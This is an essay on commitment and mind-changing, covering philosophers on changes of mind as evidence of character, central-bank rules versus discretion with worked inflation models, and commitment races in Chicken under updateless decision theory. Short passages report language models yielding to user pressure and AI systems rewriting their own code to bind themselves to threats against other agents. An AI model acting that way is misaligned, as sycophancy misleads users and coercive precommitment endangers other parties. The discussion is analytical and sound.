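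Shields argues that the best sign that someone cares about truth is that they change their mind in response to good evidence when they are likely to lose something by doing so. They may lose money, friends, reputation or pride, and any benefits from the change must not outweigh the loss. This makes selfish explanations less likely. For example, the biologist Daniel Bolnick found that a striking result he had published came from faulty code, and he asked the journal to retract the paper. He described himself as "horrified" and "mortified". People can also lose things by defending an unpopular view, but they may enjoy being the lone dissenter, whereas admitting an error also means giving up the pleasure of having been right.

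An example with invented figures shows how much more an admission of error reveals about an adviser when it would anger the employer. Suppose half of all advisers care about truth and half say whatever suits their employer, and an adviser's published claim turns out to be wrong. Those who care about truth admit it 80% of the time, regardless of the employer's view. The others admit it 10% of the time if this would anger the employer, but 70% of the time if the employer now favours the new view. An admission therefore raises the probability that the adviser cares about truth from 50% to 89% if it angers the employer, but only to 53% if it pleases the employer.

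An adviser who never makes a mistake has nothing to admit, so the observer stays at 50%. Shields makes this point with the Self-Serving Know-It-All, a person who is always right and always reasons well, but only because being right is satisfying. If error ever became more satisfying, this person would stop reasoning well. Someone who has never erred can't show that they differ from the Know-It-All.

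Shields draws the surprising conclusion from this that an ideal thinker must have made at least one mistake. One could object that the ideal thinker might always be right and also be committed to truth. Shields replies that one can't just stipulate such a commitment, because it exists only insofar as a person acts on it and persists when this is difficult. (This is a looser sense of commitment than a promise.) The reply isn't fully convincing, because the definition Shields adopts from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun includes being prepared to keep going, and a person can be prepared for difficulties that never arise. Even if a flawless record leaves an observer unsure of a person's motives, that person may still be ideal.

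### Objections to the cost test

If a community admired changes of mind, its members might change their minds to win admiration. Shields doubts that such a community exists, and cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose critics treated his frequent changes of view as a character defect. Even if a community rewarded every good habit of thought, people who admitted error would still give up the satisfaction of having been right. But Shields concedes that if a community rewarded only changes of mind, they would no longer be the best evidence.

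Someone might also enjoy being corrected. Shields answers that such a person would give themselves away by making obviously false claims just to be corrected. A person who enjoyed it only on important questions would be harder to detect, but also very unusual. A more realistic worry is a convert who becomes famous for an open-minded conversion, takes pride in it and then dismisses all further criticism. Shields says the conversion was good evidence at first, but counts for less as the rewards grow and the convert ignores new arguments.

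Others object that Shields is only describing open-mindedness, or that the people in these examples are fickle. But a scientist who refuses to take a rival school seriously may still concede publicly once others have replicated its results, which shows respect for evidence without much openness. Shields points out that the fickleness objection works only if no evidence-based change of mind that requires personal sacrifice deserves praise. People are right to be suspicious when a politician adopts a newly popular position, because the change looks like self-interest.

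*The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* (Woodard, 2025) builds on this account but puts less weight on cost. A person who joins a cult may give up friends and savings for an unsupported belief, and may feel they have gained from what outsiders see as a sacrifice. A cost makes some selfish motives less likely, but it doesn't show that the new belief is true.

### What an observer can tell apart

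Doody and Shields both treat conduct over time as evidence of character, and their conclusions conflict less than they first appear to. Doody focuses mainly on preferences and choices that others plan around, and Shields on beliefs. A supplier that revises its cost estimate but still delivers on the promised Friday reassures its customer on both counts. Doody's account also helps explain why admitting an error is hard. If nobody minded looking inconsistent, an admission would be easier to make and would reveal less. Woodard notes that making it easier to change one's mind would encourage people to do so but weaken it as a signal of character.

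An observer usually sees only that an agent has switched and must guess why. The contestant who abandons the beach holiday could have had several reasons, and these have different implications for anyone who has to rely on the contestant later.

| Reason for the switch | What would support this explanation | What to expect later |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence: a doctor has just told the contestant that they are allergic to salt water | The doctor confirms the call and when it took place | Steady choices unless something relevant comes to light |
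| New preference: skiing now sounds more fun | Little besides the contestant's own word | Further switches, possibly without warning |
| Outside pressure: the ski resort has paid the contestant | A payment or threat shortly before the switch | Choices that depend on who is applying pressure |

Doody uses the doctor's call to show how easily the appearance of irrationality can disappear. The contestant no longer seems irrational because they can point to an event between the two rounds that others can check. New preferences are the hardest to verify, and a contestant who has taken the resort's money would probably claim to have them.

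Asking people afterwards why they changed their minds helps only a little. Woodard describes how some of President Trump's cabinet nominees reversed long-held positions in 2025, when they needed the Senate's votes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, declared his support for the polio vaccine. Even sincere explanations can be wrong, because people often invent good reasons for changes that had emotional or social causes. People may also claim to have given up a view they never held.

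A record made before the change is harder to adjust. If an agent writes down what it believes, on what evidence, and what would change its mind, an observer can later compare the change with that record. The record should also show when each new piece of evidence arrived, where it came from and who stood to gain from the change. Woodard also suggests checking whether the person's earlier changes were improvements and whether others reached the same conclusion independently. Ten people who changed their minds after separate investigations provide more evidence than ten who followed a friend.

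### Agents without vanity or personal losses

Neither Doody nor Shields discusses AI agents, so applying their arguments to such agents goes beyond what they claim. Doody considers an alien with no social desires. If it puts the voucher in box B and takes box A, it has done nothing irrational, and Doody suspects that people who think otherwise are judging it as if it belonged to their own community. A program with no social desires would not be irrational for doing this either.

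The agent's partners still have to predict what it will do, however. A purchasing agent that orders goods, cancels and reorders within an hour costs its supplier money whether or not it feels embarrassed. If the agent or its owner will need that supplier again, the agent has a practical reason to be steady. But this reason is weaker than the desire Doody attributes to people, because it disappears when the agent won't deal with the supplier again or the supplier can't tell who placed the order.

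It is also less clear whose record the supplier should look at, because an owner can run many copies of a program or replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently under the same name. Hedden's duplicates suggest that the supplier doesn't need to decide whether two copies are the same agent, only whether the same program and instructions will produce the next decision. If they will, one copy's record is evidence about the others, but even a long record may be a poor guide if the owner has changed the program or instructions.

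It is harder to judge an AI agent's admission of a mistake by what the agent loses, as we might with a person's. A program loses no salary, friends or pride, so its admission leaves many explanations open. If its developers trained it to please users, it may even give way because the user wants it to. Experimenters have measured how often language models change their answers when someone merely objects. An admission can, however, work against an agent's assigned goal, as when a sales agent tells a buyer about a defect it had overlooked and loses the sale. That is better evidence than an admission that does the owner no harm, unless the owner has also told the agent to disclose defects, in which case it may only be following instructions.

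With software, though, an observer may not need to rely on what the agent loses by changing its mind. A tester can run the same program from the same starting point many times, which nobody could do with Bolnick. In one run the tester supplies a sound laboratory report that contradicts the program's answer, in another only a user's annoyance, and in a third a flawed report that the user insists is right. If the program changes its answer as readily for the annoyed user as for the sound report, it is giving way to pressure, even if it offers good reasons for the change.

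## A central bank's choice between a rule and discretion

A central bank controls a country's money supply and, through it, inflation. Firms and workers have to predict its decisions because they agree on wages and prices months or years ahead. Nobody can rerun the bank, as a tester can rerun a program, to see how it would have responded to different news. A bank that is free to reconsider can respond to bad news, but everyone who signs a contract knows that it may reconsider. Economists have put both effects into one small model, which lets them calculate the benefits and drawbacks of a commitment.

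The bank's difficulty is time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce now is not the one the agent will want to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can affect even a government that wants only what is best for the public and knows how its policies work. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know that once houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public does best if anyone may copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would discourage people from inventing.

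Until 1977 the case for rules looked weak because a central bank with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would prescribe, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains. *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004) recounts that earlier supporters of rules, such as Milton Friedman, based their case on the failings of central bankers, who work with poor data and under political pressure. Kydland and Prescott's 1977 argument for rules doesn't require policymakers to be "stupid or evil".

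### Inflation that everyone expects

In the model, output is y = π − πᵉ + ε, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level. Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected when it signed its contracts, and ε is a shock with mean zero and variance σ². Unexpected inflation raises output because wages are already fixed, so firms gain by hiring more people when prices rise faster than expected. The bank sees the shock before it acts, but the public forms its expectation earlier.

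The bank's loss is ½π² + ½(y − k)², where k is the output the bank would like. This target is above normal output because taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for society. The public has the same loss function, so the bank has no selfish aims.

Under discretion, the bank treats πᵉ as given and chooses the inflation rate with the smallest loss. At that rate, a small increase in inflation raises the first term of the loss by as much as it lowers the second, so π + (π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0. The bank therefore sets π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/2.

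Suppose k is 2. If the public expects no inflation, the bank sets inflation at 1% on average, so the forecast is too low. If the public expects 1%, the bank sets 1.5%, and if the public expects 1.5%, the bank sets 1.75%. The forecast is right on average only when the public expects 2%. In general, the forecast is right on average when πᵉ = k. Inflation is then k − ε/2, and output is ε/2, which averages zero. With k at 2, the bank creates 2% inflation in an average year and gets no extra output for it.

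Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out how a public that understands the bank's aims forms these expectations. They point out that the bank is doing the best it can in its position. If the public expects 2% inflation and there is no shock, inflation of 2% gives a loss of 4, while keeping inflation at zero would push output 2% below normal and give a loss of 8. A bank that turns strict without convincing the public causes a recession, just as a trustee that makes a commitment the investor doesn't believe ends up worse off than one that makes none.

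Barro and Gordon also argue that discretion prevents a central bank from making a long-term agreement with the public, which is the option it needs. They therefore reject the usual view that discretion is more flexible than a rule, even though it lets the bank choose any inflation rate it likes.

### What a rule costs

The simplest commitment is a fixed rule of zero inflation. Another is a contingent commitment, which sets in advance how the action will vary with circumstances. Suppose k is 2 and the shock is either 2 or −2 with equal probability, so its variance is 4.

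| Policy | Good year (ε = 2) | Bad year (ε = −2) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | inflation 1, output 1, loss 1 | inflation 3, output −1, loss 9 | 5 |
| Fixed rule, π = 0 | inflation 0, output 2, loss 0 | inflation 0, output −2, loss 8 | 4 |
| Contingent rule, π = −ε/2 | inflation −1, output 1, loss 1 | inflation 1, output −1, loss 5 | 3 |

The fixed rule ends the expected inflation, but in a bad year the whole shock falls on output. The contingent rule produces the same output as discretion in both years, with inflation 2 points lower.

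Under any rule of the form π = a + bε, the public knows the rule and expects inflation of a, so output is (1 + b)ε. The expected loss is ½(a² + b²σ²) + ½((1 + b)²σ² + k²). Higher average inflation brings no benefit because expectations rise with it, so the best value of a is zero. The terms in b are smallest at b = −½, which is why the best response is half the shock.

In good years the rule requires falling prices and a loss of 1, even though the bank could leave inflation at zero, hit its output target exactly and have no loss. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, find the same feature in a closely related model and describe it as biting the bullet. The rule requires this because, if the bank raised inflation in bad years and never lowered it in good ones, people would expect some inflation every year, and the increases in bad years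 would raise output by less.

The expected losses depend only on k and the variance of the shock.

| Policy | Expected loss | k = 2, σ² = 4 | k = 2, σ² = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | k² + σ²/4 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rule | ½(k² + σ²) | 4 | 8 |
| Contingent rule | k²/2 + σ²/4 | 3 | 5 |

Compared with the contingent rule, discretion raises the loss by k²/2 because the bank cannot commit, and the fixed rule raises it by σ²/4 because it does not respond to the shock. The fixed rule therefore beats discretion only if σ² is below 2k², which is 8 in this example. With larger shocks, a bank that can choose only between these two should keep its discretion, even though everyone will expect inflation.

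The contingent rule beats both the fixed rule and discretion whenever k and σ² are above zero. An agent that commits to a policy instead of a single action can keep most of the value of what it learns later. In the model, the bank keeps all of that value because it responds to each shock exactly as it would under discretion. A real rule would keep less, since nobody can write down a response to every shock. The public must also be able to check that the bank followed the rule.

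### Checking whether the bank kept to the rule

If people expect the bank to follow the contingent rule, the bank can reduce its loss by 1 in any year by setting inflation one point above what the rule allows. If only the bank can see the shock, it could do this and claim that the shock was 2 points worse than it was. In the model, people could later calculate the true shock from inflation and output, but output figures are much less helpful in practice.

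A central bank can act much as a sensible rule prescribes and still do badly, because someone has to estimate the numbers that go into the rule. The Taylor rule, a contingent rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in the early 1990s, sets the bank's interest rate at 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5 times the output gap, where π is inflation and the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 4% and no gap, the rate should be 7%. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) discusses the finding that the rule, calculated from the figures available at the time, fits what the Federal Reserve did from 1966 to 1979. Many economists regard those years as the worst period of American monetary policy since the Great Depression. The main problem was that officials greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce.

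Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules that are easy to understand, so that any departure is obvious. They suggested that Congress could legislate monetary rules that take effect only after two years, which would make it almost impossible to adjust policy to current conditions. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, notes that legislators can't plan for events they haven't imagined, and that a vague escape clause invites abuse. A more detailed law would cover more cases, but if only the government finds it worthwhile to follow all the relevant facts, nobody else can tell whether it is complying.

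### A banker with different aims

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed a commitment that doesn't require the public to see the shock. The government appoints a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and lets the banker make the decisions. The public then needs to know only what the banker wants.

If the banker multiplies the inflation term of the loss by a weight w, solving as before gives inflation of k/w − ε/(1 + w). With σ² at 12, a banker with a weight of 2 halves average inflation from 2% to 1% and offsets a third of each shock instead of half. The public's expected loss, still measured by its own preferences, falls from 7 to about 5.8. A much stricter banker would hardly respond to shocks, and the loss would rise towards the 8 of the fixed rule, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker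 puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The best weight in this example is about 2.1. With σ² at 4 it is about 3.2, because the public loses less when the banker neglects small shocks.

Other economists objected that changing the banker's weight needlessly distorts the response to shocks. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* recommends changing the inflation target instead, to the best inflation rate minus the expected bias. Here the target would be −2%. A banker who aims at −2% but otherwise shares the public's preferences produces zero inflation on average, still offsets half of each shock, and achieves the contingent rule's loss of 5. But Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, show that the conservative banker can be useful again if workers learn something about the shock before they sign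 their contracts. The bias then varies with what they have learned, so a fixed target can't always cancel it.

All these schemes assume that the government will leave the banker alone. Rogoff admits that once people have signed their contracts, Congress will sincerely want more inflation than the banker allows. Independence helps only because overturning it takes time, with hearings, debates and opponents who can delay a vote. Some critics think a government that truly disagreed would overrule the bank at once. The economist Matthew Canzoneri also objected that the public can never be certain what a banker wants. Rogoff replies that it doesn't need certainty, because a candidate's career, friends and past statements provide some evidence.

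### Discretion up to a limit

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, look for the best arrangement when the bank shares the public's aims but has information that the public lacks. Tight limits on the bank prevent surprise inflation but also prevent useful responses to that information. They prove that in a broad class of cases the best solution is to let the bank choose any inflation rate up to a cap. Economists call this bounded discretion.

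The small model shows how a cap works. Suppose the shock, ε, is equally likely to take any value between −6 and 6, so its variance is 12, and the law caps inflation at 1.25%. People now expect inflation of 0.5%, so the bank would like to set inflation at 1.25 − ε/2. It can do so when the shock is positive, but has to stop at the cap when the shock is negative. Inflation then averages 0.5%, so the public's forecast is correct.

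The expected loss is about 6.1, compared with 7 under full discretion and 8 under the fixed rule. The best cap, about 1.6%, lowers it to 6.0. The contingent rule would lower it to 5, so even with the best cap, the public's inability to see the shock adds about 1 to the loss. Rogoff's banker does a little better than the cap in this example, but only because the government can find someone whose preferences differ from its own in the right way.

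Athey and colleagues find that the cap should be lower when the temptation to create inflation is greater relative to the importance of the bank's information. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion. In the small model this happens when shocks always stay between −2 and 2. A bank that people expect to deliver zero inflation would then never want inflation below zero. The best cap is zero, and the bank always stays at it.

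Athey and colleagues prove that the cap shouldn't tighten after a year of high inflation, even as a punishment, provided that the distribution of shocks meets a technical condition. In an interview with Clement, Kehoe explained that the bank and the public aren't competing for resources, so the public gains nothing by gradually taking away the bank's authority. This result depends on the model. In *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, Fujiwara uses a newer model of how firms set prices and finds that the bank should have a lower limit as well as an upper one, both depending on what has happened before.

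Kehoe takes these results largely as an argument against discretion, though they may seem to support central bankers who want room for judgment, such as Alan Greenspan. In the model, the case for discretion depends entirely on the bank having information that the public lacks, and Kehoe doubts that it has much. If the public has the same information, it can write the response into a rule and hold the bank to it. Greenspan argued in 2004, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, that simple rules fail at crucial moments. Athey and colleagues accept escape clauses for rare and exotic events, which they don't count as discretion, so their disagreement with Greenspan is mainly about ordinary years.

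Someone making a savings plan faces a similar choice. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who expects to learn more about their own needs but also to be tempted to overspend. The best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. For example, a person with an income of $1,000 a month might have to save at least $200 but be free to save more. They also identify conditions under which this minimum is the only restriction needed. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in a *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the results. They showed that the best plan can also involve "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody, and that this penalty can fall even on people with the most urgent need for cash.

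The saver binds themselves because they expect to want the wrong thing later. A restriction can help them even though nobody else is predicting what they will do. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an agent whose preferences stay the same. The bank's preferences never change. It is tempted instead because people have already signed contracts that they can't immediately revise.

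### Reputation in place of a rule

A formal rule may be unnecessary if the bank cares enough about its reputation. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation*, Barro and Gordon suppose that people trust the bank's announced rule as long as inflation matches what they expected. If the bank cheats, people expect discretionary inflation the next year and then trust the rule again. Under the contingent rule with k at 2, cheating then reduces the bank's loss by 1 this year and increases it by 2 the next. A bank that gives next year's losses more than half the weight of this year's will keep to the rule.

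Barro and Gordon's own model is less favourable to reputation. In it, each extra point of surprise inflation is as useful as the last, and the gain from breaking a zero-inflation rule equals the next year's punishment. Because the punishment comes later, the bank gives it less weight, so people can't expect zero inflation. Reputation can still keep inflation below the discretionary level, and it works better the more the bank cares about the future.

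In *A Positive Theory*, Barro and Gordon call reputation a "fragile approximation" to a rule. It can fail if unemployment rises so far that the benefit of surprise inflation outweighs the later harm, or if people can't tell whether the bank caused the inflation they see. A bank that has lost its reputation also has a reason to declare a new era and ask for trust it hasn't earned. The theory also doesn't determine how long the public will stay suspicious. Rogoff nevertheless thinks reputation copes better than a constitutional amendment with events nobody planned for. He adds that a constitution may itself depend on reputation, since people keep to it partly because they fear what would follow if they didn't.

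The inflation that followed the Covid pandemic provides some evidence that a central bank which has kept its word for decades can depart from its usual policy without the public expecting it to do so every year. The pandemic shifted demand from services to goods, and the Federal Reserve chose to tolerate a temporary rise in inflation rather than force other prices down. Early in 2022 its interest rate was more than 11 percentage points below what the Taylor rule implied, the largest gap on record. Even so, Nakamura and colleagues find that forecasts of long-run inflation hardly moved. Across countries, the central banks that raised rates most had the most inflation, and those with low inflation over the previous 30 years were able to respond less. This is a correlation among a limited number of countries, which didn't all suffer the same shocks, and those with a record of low inflation may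 also have other strengths.

Nakamura and colleagues warn that responding mildly to a temporary shock uses up trust, and that it might not work again while people remember the last time. The public can rarely be sure at the time whether a shock is temporary, and it knows that the bank would rather not raise rates. One remedy they describe is for the bank to name in advance the published figures that would justify a mild response. Many central banks already emphasise core inflation, which gives less weight to changes in commodity prices. When oil becomes more expensive, anyone can compare core and headline inflation to see how much of the rise the bank has a reason to ignore.

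## Committing too early in a game of Chicken

A central bank's contingent rule covers known kinds of shock. But an agent can commit to a plan before it has thought of a possibility that turns out to matter. Agents are most likely to make this mistake when the first to commit gains an advantage, because each then has a reason to hurry.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or dare (drive straight on). *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a brinkmanship game modelling actions that are catastrophic if both sides take them. In the version below, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each driver loses 10 if they crash.

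| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| First driver dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to dare if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will dare. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

Suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, and the second driver sees it. The second driver now gets −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, and so swerves. Like Schelling's house buyer, the first driver wins by giving up an option.

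If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Let r be the probability that the other driver throws theirs out. Throwing out the wheel then has an average payoff of −10r. A driver who keeps the wheel gets −1 if the other has thrown theirs out and −0.5 if both keep their wheels and swerve, for an average of −0.5 − 0.5r. Throwing out the wheel is therefore better only if r is below 1/19, or about 5%.

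### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that some agents will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. These agents choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, but also give in to credible threats themselves. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

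An agent that can predict another's commitment, for example by reading its code, responds as though the commitment had already happened. An agent can therefore commit "first" without committing earlier in clock time. It can even influence opponents it has never met, as long as it commits before working out what they will do. If it thinks for longer, it may discover an opponent's commitment and have to give way, but it also needs to think to find out which commitments are wise.

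In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. The first defines it as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they have to share 100 units of computing time, and the first can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33 and the second 67. If each demands the share it considers fair, each will see the other's demand as bullying and be committed to punishing it.

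People rarely carry out devastating threats against each other. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to find this easier, because they can bind themselves by changing their own code and may have less reason to worry about their reputation. But Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, and doesn't expect disaster by default.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also names commitment races as a danger and warns that a few agents' commitments could trigger others throughout a network. Its lighter example of a mistaken commitment is Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, which some people have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

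### Alice and the predictor

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan that specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected payoff according to its prior, the probabilities it started with, and keeps following that policy even after its beliefs change. It can still learn, but what it learns affects its actions only in the ways the policy specifies. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. On first learning of the idea, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't really bind anyone.

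*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never considered. In the paper's model, an agent called Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first. A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole policy without error and makes the move that is best for itself. Alice sees this move before making her own.

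If the predictor swerves, Alice dares and gets 0, so she only has to decide what to do if it dares. If her policy is to swerve in that case, the predictor will dare and she will get −1. If her policy is to dare, the predictor will swerve and she will get 0. Her best policy is therefore to dare whatever the predictor does, even though she would do 9 better by swerving if it dared.

Alice may also face a "crazy" predictor, which dares regardless of her policy. Such a predictor might have unusual preferences or have predicted her policy wrongly, so it needn't be irrational. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Always daring gives Alice 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so its expected payoff is −10p. Swerving when the predictor dares gives her −1 against either, so she should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

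If p is lower, an updateless Alice plans to always dare. A normal predictor would then swerve, so if she sees the predictor dare, she knows it is crazy. She dares anyway and crashes, much like the blackmail victim who refuses to pay in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

### A possibility Alice hadn't considered

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she hasn't assigned them any probability, even a low one. As far as she can tell, always daring is certain to give her 0. Then the predictor dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of crazy predictors, though she might instead suspect that her senses have deceived her. Thinking of a possibility for the first time, rather than learning which known possibility is true, is called awareness growth.

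Game theorists represent such situations with several game trees instead of one. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes a "forest" with one tree for each level of awareness, where a player at a point in a detailed tree may still see the game as a simpler one. Alice's first tree contains only the normal predictor. When the predictor dares, she becomes aware of a fuller tree containing both kinds of predictor.

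A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of all the possibilities it knows of now, then follows the best policy under that prior. With ordinary updating, Alice would instead take the predictor's move as evidence and do whatever now seemed best. The table gives the expected payoff of each approach, averaged over both kinds of predictor and accounting for the normal predictor's response to her policy.

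| Alice's approach | If p should have been 5% | If p should have been 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dares, −0.5 | dares, −3 |
| Ordinary updating | swerves, −1 | swerves, −1 |
| Open-minded | dares, −0.5 | swerves, −1 |

An open-minded Alice therefore gives way after a surprise only if the new possibility should have had enough weight from the beginning to change her plan.

This makes the choice of p crucial, and Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should set it. If she gave every hypothesis equal weight, p would be one half and she would swerve. They find it slightly more realistic for her to consider what evolutionary processes might have shaped her opponents, and how often those processes would produce an opponent that always dares. Under a popular principle called reverse Bayesianism, she should preserve the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses, but the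 principle doesn't directly determine what probability to give a new one. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old hypotheses.

### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose p should have been 30%, so that an open-minded Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, she will think of them and swerve, whereas if it swerves, she will never think of them and will dare. It therefore dares, and Alice gets −1, though it would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

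Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of opponent does best by expanding the agent's awareness, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have under its earlier plan. Alice can avoid this by keeping her mind closed, but she then does worse on average. An open-minded Alice gets 1 less than a closed-minded one in the 70% of cases where the predictor is normal and 9 more in the 30% where it is crazy, for an average gain of 2.

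Once the predictor has dared, Alice can only dare or swerve. A policy of daring makes her unexploitable but is worth −3. A policy of swerving is worth −1, but a normal predictor will exploit her. The same conflict arises whenever p is above 1/10, so no general method can guarantee a policy that is both unexploitable and best according to the agent's improved understanding. When p is below 1/10, always daring meets both conditions.

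One compromise is to be open-minded except when this would make the agent exploitable. In this game, such an agent behaves like a closed-minded one and crashes into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer full open-mindedness. If Alice wants the best policy under her new prior, she has to accept that a normal predictor will sometimes take advantage of her. Knowing about crazy predictors from the start would not have helped her, because with p at 30% she would have planned to swerve then too, and a normal predictor would still have dared.

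A closed-minded agent can also be left without a plan, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids its intended move. But Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment.

### Commitments that Alice can revoke

Critics of open-mindedness object that an agent gives up value if it can revoke a commitment at all. A driver who throws out the steering wheel but keeps a spare under the seat won't frighten anyone who knows about the spare. If nearly all predictors are normal, Alice gains little from being able to change her mind, and that ability may keep her from winning.

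Defenders reply that Alice revokes her commitment only if she would not have made it with the prior she now thinks she should have had. If crazy predictors are rare and her prior reflects this, she keeps daring and normal predictors keep swerving. The objection is much stronger if Alice is bad at setting priors. If she gives every new idea a probability of one half, anyone can make her swerve by suggesting a frightening possibility.

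From the start, Alice could also have allowed for possibilities she hadn't thought of. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a similar catch-all option, which stands for every act an agent has not yet considered. If Alice had given a probability above 10% to "something I haven't thought of will make daring end in a crash", she would have planned to swerve. Such an allowance makes rash commitments less likely, but she still has to decide what to do when a specific possibility occurs to her.

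A more damaging objection is that open-mindedness restarts the race to commit. If Alice revises her policy whenever she learns of new possibilities, her opponents can compete to influence which ones she learns of. One of them could commit to an outlandish strategy just so that she would discover it, give it weight in her revised prior and adapt to it. Defenders reply that others then have a reason to tell Alice only about possibilities she would have wanted to know about from the start. She may well have wanted to know about each one, but an opponent can still mention only those that favour giving way. Alice can't easily tell that the ones that favour holding firm are missing if she has never thought of them.

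DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* questions whether agents like Alice have made a commitment at all. Building on Hedden's time-slice rationality, it argues that forming an intention doesn't bind the later self who has to act on it. Once the predictor has dared, Alice can't change its move, and swerving is better for her. If she had bound herself to dare, she would have nothing left to decide. If she had only intended to dare, a good predictor would have foreseen that she would swerve, and her intention would have gained her nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that it can make sense for an agent to bind itself if it is able to, but worries that people overestimate how much their intentions can achieve.

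### Learning without giving way

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face a trade-off that no decision theory removes. If an agent lets its actions depend on a piece of information, it can respond well to that information, but others may be able to exploit how it responds. If it doesn't, it is harder to exploit but may do something foolish. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the agent must still use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different priors may decide differently, so two updateless agents can still crash.

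Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it becomes more able to beat a person, but no more able to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto sees open-mindedness as a way of exploring which partial commitments are likely to be safe, but doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

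*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that agents using updateless decision theory (UDT) may fail to learn unless they are open-minded. To learn what kind of world it is in, an agent needs a broad prior that includes many strange hypotheses, but an updateless agent keeps giving weight to hypotheses even after its evidence rules them out. In one example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is ordinary updating. Even after finding itself on Earth, the agent turns down bargains that only an updateless agent would accept, because accepting them would have forfeited the lizards' reward.

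In another example, a being called Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent it came up tails, and asks for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. By the agent's prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Omega then comes back every week with the same request about the same toss, and the agent pays every time.

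Demski suggests that an agent might treat heads and tails as two parties who bargain with each other. Suppose it starts with $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases. If it never pays, the product is 500 × 500, or 250,000. If it pays twice, it ends with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, and the product is 6,150,000. If it pays all five times, it has nothing left after tails and the product is zero. Paying twice gives the highest possible product, so the agent stops there. Demski admits that this analysis is only a sketch.

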